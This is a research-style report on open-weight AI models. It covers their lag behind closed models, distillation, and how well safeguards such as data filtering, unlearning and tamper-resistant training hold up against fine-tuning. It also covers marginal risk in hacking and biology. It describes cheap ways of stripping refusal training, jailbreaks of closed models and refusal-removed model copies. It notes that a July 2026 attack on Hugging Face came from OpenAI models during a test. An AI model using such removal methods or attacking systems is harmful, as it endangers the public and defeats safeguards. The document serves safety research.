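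Small students also lose breadth, falling further behind R1 in science than in mathematics. R1 scored 97.3% on the mathematics test and 71.5% on the science test. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% and 33.8%.

Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation can save a developer several-fold in compute, but probably not ten-fold. Adding this to the formula gives a rough idea of what it could do to the lag. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of d, the wait becomes ln(G/d) / ln r. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

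| Yearly fall in compute needed | No distillation | Three-fold saving | Five-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |

At the six-fold rate, followers would have to rely mainly on distillation to achieve the lags of three to eight months that evaluators have measured. At the sixty-fold rate, a follower could come within that range without distillation. The American official and the people close to Chinese developers could therefore be looking at the same lag but disagreeing about how fast the compute needed for training falls. The formula ignores growth in the follower's own compute, which would shorten all the estimated lags.

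### Distillation and Kimi K3's hacking scores

Nobody has tested The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because Claude's classifiers kept hacking material out of the outputs Moonshot allegedly collected. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same teacher's answers, with the teacher's classifiers on for one copy and off for the other, and comparing the copies' hacking ability in a secure laboratory.

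A simpler explanation is that Moonshot hadn't yet trained Kimi K3 much on the relevant skills. The improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this, and so does GLM-5.3, which became good at hacking even though the US agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation. If The Decoder is right, classifiers on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, but only until an open-weight developer trains those skills itself.

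### Why companies publish their weights

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to give their models away. They have less money and hardware than American companies, and releasing the weights for free helps them reach customers abroad. Morningstar analyst Chelsey Tam told CNN that many organisations like to host a model themselves because it keeps sensitive data under their control.

It's harder to earn money from open models. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Moonshot tries to recover some income through its licence terms for large hosting companies, but TechInformed reports that those terms don't apply to companies that use Kimi K3 only internally.

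Companies change their minds about openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. As of April 2026, Alibaba published most of its models but kept the best ones closed, as it had since mid-2024.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed, and then said it would eventually offer open versions. It resumed publishing weights that October with Muse Spark Open.

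These decisions can change the lag immediately. By Raschka's estimates, the best American open-weight model is nearly twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one. If no Chinese developer had published its weights, the lag could therefore have been nearly twice as long, even with no change in what companies could build.

### What could widen the gap

American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. By the formula above, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds about five months to the wait at the six-fold rate, or two months at the sixty-fold rate. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much so far, which would explain why the lag hasn't either. It expects American data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each to widen the compute gap in the near term. It thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three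 years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Chinese developers can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, Hamit (2026) reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand. If he is right, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of how well a developer can do without advanced chips. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new users days after launching Kimi K3.

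Large-scale reinforcement learning also burdens followers more than leaders. A model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Long tasks take a lot of compute because the model must complete an attempt before it gets a score. The developer also has to build environments for the model to practise in. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, thinks distillation can't replace this work.

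Distillation can make the work cheaper, though. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers use models like Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement in hacking suggests that at least one Chinese developer can already get a lot from the later stages of training.

Closed developers can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. In April, Epoch AI judged the benefit noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders would then pull ahead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because they can run more copies of better models.

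Keeping a model private also prevents competitors from distilling it. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Fable was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training. These delays lengthen open-weight models' true lag behind the best closed models, including unreleased ones. But they can make the lag behind released models look shorter, since open-weight models have more time to catch up with them. scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success.

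Closed developers are also making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that limits the extraction of Claude's reasoning by restricting edits to earlier parts of a conversation. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. There is no public evidence yet on how well either approach works.

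### Who can run the largest models

Even when anyone can download a model, few people may have hardware with enough memory to run it. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers often train with two bytes per parameter, and users can compress the weights to one byte or half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality.

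| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.4 TB |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 1.5 TB | 0.4 TB |
| 32-billion-parameter R1 student | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |

A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3 would fill 44 of these cards even at half a byte per parameter, not counting the memory needed for the text it is processing. Many large models run faster by using only some of their parameters for each token, but the machine still has to store all of them.

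In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Its list of research on open-weight models included no update to that study by the end of October 2026. The investor Tunguz offers a possible update in *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, claiming that a Google model that runs on a phone matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. That claim relies largely on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that predates reasoning models, so it shows little about long or dangerous tasks.

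Mozilla found a 23-point gap for models that run on a single graphics processor. That gap can't be converted into months, but it is no reason to assume that Kimi K3's abilities will reach home computers by July 2027. The largest models have grown, and distilling one into a much smaller model loses some of its abilities.

Renting is a more realistic route for most people. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering benchmarks falls five- to ten-fold a year. If hacking follows the same trend, a Firefox attack that cost about $1,000 to develop with GLM-5.3 in October 2026 would cost $100 to $200 a year later. The price of use may therefore fall quickly even if most people still can't afford the hardware for the largest models.

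### What to watch in 2027

scaling01's forecasts can be checked soon. They have Moonshot reaching Claude Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February 2027. The central date for Z.ai is 31 December, with a range that ends on 21 April. An open-weight model that reached 161 early in these ranges would suggest a shrinking lag, and a miss by both companies would suggest a growing one.

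| Observation | Gap closing | Gap widening |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress on the ECI | Stays near 14 to 15 points a year while open-weight models gain faster | Speeds up and open-weight models don't follow |
| Private tests and long tasks | Open-weight models catch up there as well as on public tests | They improve mainly on public tests |
| Measures against distillation | Chinese models keep improving at the same rate | Their progress slows, especially in skills they allegedly copied |
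| Chinese access to compute | Domestic production, smuggling or rental makes up for the controls | New restrictions, which Washington announced in November, leave developers short |
| Release decisions | Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their best weights promptly | They delay them or sell access to their best models instead |

A sudden acceleration at the frontier would be an important sign that closed developers are using their own models to speed up their research. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. The method needs scores for the newest models, so it would miss an acceleration among models that developers keep to themselves.

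## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Safeguards have not reliably survived the release of a model's weights so far. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of them from AISI, note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards hold up well against manipulative prompts.

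Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that are more tamper-resistant, meaning harder to undo. The best one so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but reversing this cost less than $100 in computing on the small models researchers have tested. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make robust. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, and think it's unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

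### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about the biology relevant to weapons, so they used a program to search each document for technical terms on a list. They kept about 92% of the documents in the main training set, which had too few of these terms to raise concern, and dropped the other 8%, many of which were harmless.

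The researchers compared two filters in the last phase of training, which used more specialised text. The strict filter again dropped every document that the word search had flagged, or 9.4% of the total. The other filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, that could identify many of the harmless ones. This filter dropped 5.0% of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

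O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models can do well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities showed no decline.

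The researchers then tried to undo their own safeguard by training the models on relevant biology text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those protections but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

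This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run cost about $50, and they interpret the experiment as showing that this much training can restore what the filter removed. The run used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Undoing the filtering therefore costs far less than training the model did.

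Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the computation. The biology collection the researchers used was fairly harmless, and it was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think a high-quality collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help, but they don't know how good the collection would have to be.

This obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some leave out data on viruses as a precaution. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the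 properties of viral proteins, but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins.

Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost at most $79 for the largest model, but the cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Filtering out some families of viruses had little effect on the models' performance on other families. Maiwald and colleagues therefore think that controlling access to the most sensitive biological data could help. Their tests measured the models' predictions about proteins, not whether someone could use the models to cause harm.

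A user can also get around filtering by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Someone with the right document, or with a search tool connected to the model, can therefore make up for much of what the filter removed.

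O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find the same paper without the model, so the model adds less to the danger. This is less reassuring if the person wouldn't know what to search for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. The same may be true of models, which would make a filtered model a worse research assistant even with a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

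### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training data. It works less well for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is knowledge of the first kind, so a developer can filter it out and still have a model that writes software and summarises contracts.

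Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. It needs the same skills to fix bugs. Filtering hacking guides out of the training data doesn't remove those skills, and filtering out code would make the model useless to programmers. This probably helps explain why Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at finding flaws.

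Supplying information in the prompt is also a bigger problem in hacking, because an attacker normally gives the model access to the target software, which provides much of the information the model needs. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published.

A model can also learn hacking by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. A well-funded attacker might train a filtered model this way and would need far fewer documents about hacking. Practice is much slower in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

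Filtering has limits within science too. From the experiments so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is more durable when developers remove a whole field than when they remove a niche topic. This may be because models can work out some of the missing knowledge from related material. Removing a whole field makes this harder but also removes more knowledge useful to doctors and researchers.

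### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Developers can use them when they find a problem in testing late in development, instead of retraining the model from scratch.

Circuit breaking is one of the strongest of these methods. It trains the model on harmful and harmless text together. The training pushes the model's internal calculations on harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that the model can no longer use what it has learned, while keeping its calculations on harmless text close to what they were.

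Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from answering dangerous questions when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both protections did best overall, but none of them held up when the researchers combined further training with a prompt that contained the answer.

Unlearning's main weakness is that it seems to hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, so a company could easily undo the protection by accident.

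It's less clear how much better filtering is. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found a much smaller advantage for the same kind of filtering, which removes whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after this filtering as after unlearning. Removing only the dangerous tokens within documents raised the ratio to 13.

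Model size may explain part of this difference. Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage grew as models got larger, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were almost four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. The two teams also used different unlearning methods as the comparison for filtering. Filtering lasted longer in both studies, but neither result is a safe basis for predicting its advantage in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

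O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about dangerous biology. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### Training that makes later changes costly

A developer can also try to make the weights harder to modify. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR in August 2024. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards still work afterward. If this succeeds, a real attacker has to do much more training to remove the safeguards.

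In two later studies, TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and made the models less fluent and less capable. O'Brien and colleagues cite these studies but left TAR out of their own comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to use.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested it again in *TamperBench*, a larger study of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. For each kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth.

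Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective kind of tampering. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18% of general knowledge questions correctly, while the ordinary version answered about 45%. Few developers would accept such a loss for so little protection. Most of the lost points came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

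Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR and six other defences to three models. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Early tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are just as easy to tamper with.

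The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and only a small share of harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one defence for this attack, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help against careless or half-hearted changes, even though they fail against a serious attacker.

Developers of defences often report much better results than outsiders get. Casper and colleagues write that published defences often claim to withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while in independent tests the best of them withstand several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that researchers train a defence against a narrow set of attacks, and a real attacker can choose others.

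### Newer approaches

**Suppression during training.** *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with unlearning during training, alternating normal training with steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi tested this using medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the ability to predict medical text took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

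This is one of the most encouraging results so far, though it comes from a small model. If the same multiple applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, undoing the safeguard would take about 1% as many tokens as the original training, up from 0.06%. A company or a government could still easily afford that, but a hobbyist with a large model might not be able to. Suppression can also make the model worse at predicting other text, though Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off improved as models got larger.

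**Removable modules.** Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that train a model to keep dangerous knowledge in a small, separate set of weights. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users such as vaccine researchers. A developer who filters the training data instead would have to train two models to get the same result. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown that this works only at small scale.

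A developer could publish weights in encrypted form, so that they run only on approved hardware or with a key the developer controls. In one version, the developer encrypts both the model and the user's input, and the computer runs the model without decrypting either. Casper and colleagues write that current systems can do this in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters; Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 25,000 times as many.

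Tying a model to approved chips avoids these slow calculations, but every user then needs those chips. A developer could also publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. This would make the model slower, because the two parts have to communicate for every token. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though how hard that would be for a very large model is unknown.

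These forms of encryption and splitting give developers back some control by taking away some of the user's freedom. A hospital that chose open weights so that no supplier could switch its model off would lose that protection. Casper and colleagues don't count the results as open-weight models in the usual sense, since users can't run the full model independently. They see these methods mainly as possible intermediate steps before a full release.

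### How to measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance depends on how much data, computation and skill an attacker needs. Researchers often report only the number of training steps, which is hard to interpret because a step can include a handful of examples or thousands. O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps of about 30,000 tokens each, but another team could report the same number of steps after training on a tenth as many tokens.

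The number of tokens is a better measure of the amount of training, and it can be turned into an approximate cost. For a standard model, the computation needed is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, this gives about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion calculations). At the prices and speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that costs about $42, close to their own estimate of $50.

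Retraining a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 743 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens would cost about $4,500. The actual cost could be lower, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, or higher, because larger models may need more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less retraining relative to their original training. Either way, the cost would be small for a professional criminal group.

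| Safeguard | Model | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Defences added after training | Various language models | Several hundred steps at most, in outside tests |
| Filtering out biology documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens, or about $50 of computing |
| Filtering out viral proteins | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs, or $47–79 of computing |
| Filtering and suppression of medical text | 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone |

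These costs don't include the work of finding and preparing the data. For a full measurement, evaluators would include that work and report whether the data is public, since a million tokens of rare laboratory knowledge may be harder to get than a billion tokens of ordinary text. They could have specialists try to assemble a harmless equivalent dataset and record how long it takes.

Skill is the hardest part to measure. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools that other people have made, while skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and the best-resourced attackers have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer. An evaluator could give people from each group the same model and a fixed budget, and see who succeeds.

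A professional team can publish its modified model for everyone else to use. The most important number is therefore the lowest cost at which any able and willing team could modify and publish the model. Extra cost still helps if it reduces the number of such teams or delays them while defenders prepare.

The modified model also has to remain useful. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when they maximised harmful answers and ignored the damage to its other abilities. Its harmfulness score was very high, but it had probably lost much of the ability it would need to help anyone. Evaluators will overestimate the danger if they ignore this loss of ability, though they will underestimate it if they try only a few attacks.

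### Testing the worst case before release

If a developer can't rely on safeguards after release, it needs to know what its model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It then compared the results with those of existing open and closed models to estimate how much danger the release would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes the method.

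Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests show only the least a model can do, since an attacker may get more out of it. Deliberately tampering with the model gives a better estimate of the upper limit, and the developer is well placed to do this because it knows the model and has more computing power than most attackers. Someone may still exceed that estimate later with a better training method or specialised data that the developer lacked.

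Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. A developer may reasonably decide that a release adds little risk if people can already download a similar model. But if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can pass this test while the total danger keeps growing. Comparing each model with a fixed danger level as well would reveal the increase.

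Worst-case testing can change the decision to release a model, though it doesn't make the model safer. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add monitoring or account bans later. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Tests run with the safeguards in place would then become less informative as models grow.

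Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In a March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. Later that year, Meta published results for Muse Spark Open's safety training and Moonshot published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro's data filtering, but neither set of results shows what someone could do after retraining the model.

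Moonshot published the unfiltered version's score at finding software flaws. An attacker who fully reversed the filtering might get a similar score, and one who added further hacking training might do better.

In their account of GLM-5.3's staged release, Tse and colleagues don't say whether the safety evaluations included fine-tuning the model for harm. In their framework, published in November and written with Z.ai's help, they call such tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.ai's next major model will be the first chance to see whether the company follows its own advice.

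## How much does open release add to harm, and how much to defence?

An open-weight model with its safeguards removed does extra harm only if it lets people do harmful things they couldn't do before, or makes harmful things they could already do cheaper or easier. Researchers call this extra harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models and which defences already limit it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open release adds to the harm, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state what the estimate assumes.

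How much an open-weight model adds to harm depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a search engine but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards fail easily. Some closed models' safeguards do fail easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that each worked on a wide range of requests.

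Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show that open-weight models had made anything worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers also assessed two threats themselves in early 2024. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

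The method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### A hacking case

Criminal gangs already break into company networks using free software that tests programs for flaws. They have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while a company has to defend against all of them. Companies already defend themselves with regular updates, rewards for people who report flaws, and layers of protection that keep one flaw from exposing everything.

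In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws. These models have since become much better at hacking, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's tests showed.

For this gang, the relevant comparison is with the closed models it can buy, which have their safeguards on. The Next Web describes tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. A gang that can't get past a closed model's safeguards therefore gains more from an open-weight release than a lag of a few months suggests. If it can get past them, it gains less, though it still avoids the risk of losing its account.

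Hardware is less of an obstacle than it was for the largest models. A September 2026 post on the blog jyn.dev estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. Its author had no hacking scores for Flash and assumed it was nearly as good as the full GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects criminals to get around the hardware problem by selling each other access to open-weight models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

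OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may be overstated, because Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models at building attacks. GLM-5.3's stronger results in Anthropic's tests weaken that argument.

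Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the marginal risk in hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them. Companies with early access to models such as Claude Mythos Preview still have that advantage, but many others don't. The marginal risk has therefore probably risen since 2024, mainly because of attackers who lack skilled staff and for targets that are slow to fix their systems.

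### A biology case

A person with almost no laboratory experience who wants to make a known virus can already find much of the written information online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding such information, and they doubt that information is the main obstacle. The practical work is difficult, and companies that make DNA can check orders. To estimate what a model adds, researchers need to know whether it helps people in a laboratory.

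*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody received laboratory instructions or training beyond safety, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

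| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), and participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

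The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells. When participants asked about assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Some participants also made little use of what the models could do, and 40% never uploaded a photo of their work.

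The trial was also too small for such a difficult set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect that might still matter.

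Hong and colleagues tested only closed models, but had their safety classifiers turned off, so participants had roughly what a downloaded model of the same ability would give them. The models included GPT-5 for the last two weeks of the trial, and CAISI later judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall. The trial may therefore be a rough guide to what the open-weight models of spring 2026 could add, if their knowledge of biology kept pace with their general ability.

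The trial is much weaker evidence about today's best models. According to The Next Web, SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. This suggests that open-weight models have passed the ones in the trial. Newer models can work on a problem for much longer, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because specialised biology tools already make fewer of the errors that held participants back. But the trial was easier than real life in one respect, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. No similar trial of 2026 models seems to be public.

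A simple calculation shows why the trial can't settle how much harm a release would add:

added harm = attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten people a year try to cause a pandemic, each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and a success would kill a million people. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 40 expected deaths a year. If the original chance is one in 1,000, the same multiplier adds 4,000. All these inputs except the 1.4 are invented. The trial estimates the multiplier, with a wide margin of error, but not the original chance of success or the number of people who would try. In hacking, each success usually does much less damage, but there are far more attempts, and investigators can learn from them.

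### Recorded misuse

The best-documented cases of recent misuse involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. In 2026, it disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

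The evidence on open-weight models is less specific. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of computers that ran such models and were reachable from the internet. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the study, they found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's safeguards. They could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, but they could not read the instructions given to the other three-quarters.

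These figures show an opportunity for misuse, but they don't measure how many people were harmed. The researchers listed possible uses including hacking, fraud, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. Some owners could also become victims, because hackers can take over an exposed computer and use its model to write spam or phishing emails. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. Such models are easy to find, but some of the people who download them are researchers or hobbyists.

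Misuse of privately run models is harder to record because the developer has no logs of it. Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests had passed through its servers. A victim usually sees only the attack, which may look the same whichever model the attacker used.

Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but still couldn't tell whether the model behind them was closed or open-weight. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models during a test. If criminals had been running a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had records that could identify the model.

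Different detection rates can badly distort a comparison of misuse between closed and open-weight models. Suppose there are 100 serious cases of misuse with each kind of model, and investigators identify 30 of the closed cases but only 2 of the open-weight ones. The public record would then contain 15 times as many closed cases, even though the real numbers were equal. The real numbers may also differ, since closed models are more capable and easy to use without special hardware. The record is too uneven to show which kind of model people misuse more.

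### What defenders gain from open weights

Organisations that run a model themselves can keep their data private, which matters for hospitals, banks and anyone investigating an attack. They can also adapt the model to their work and pay only for the computing.

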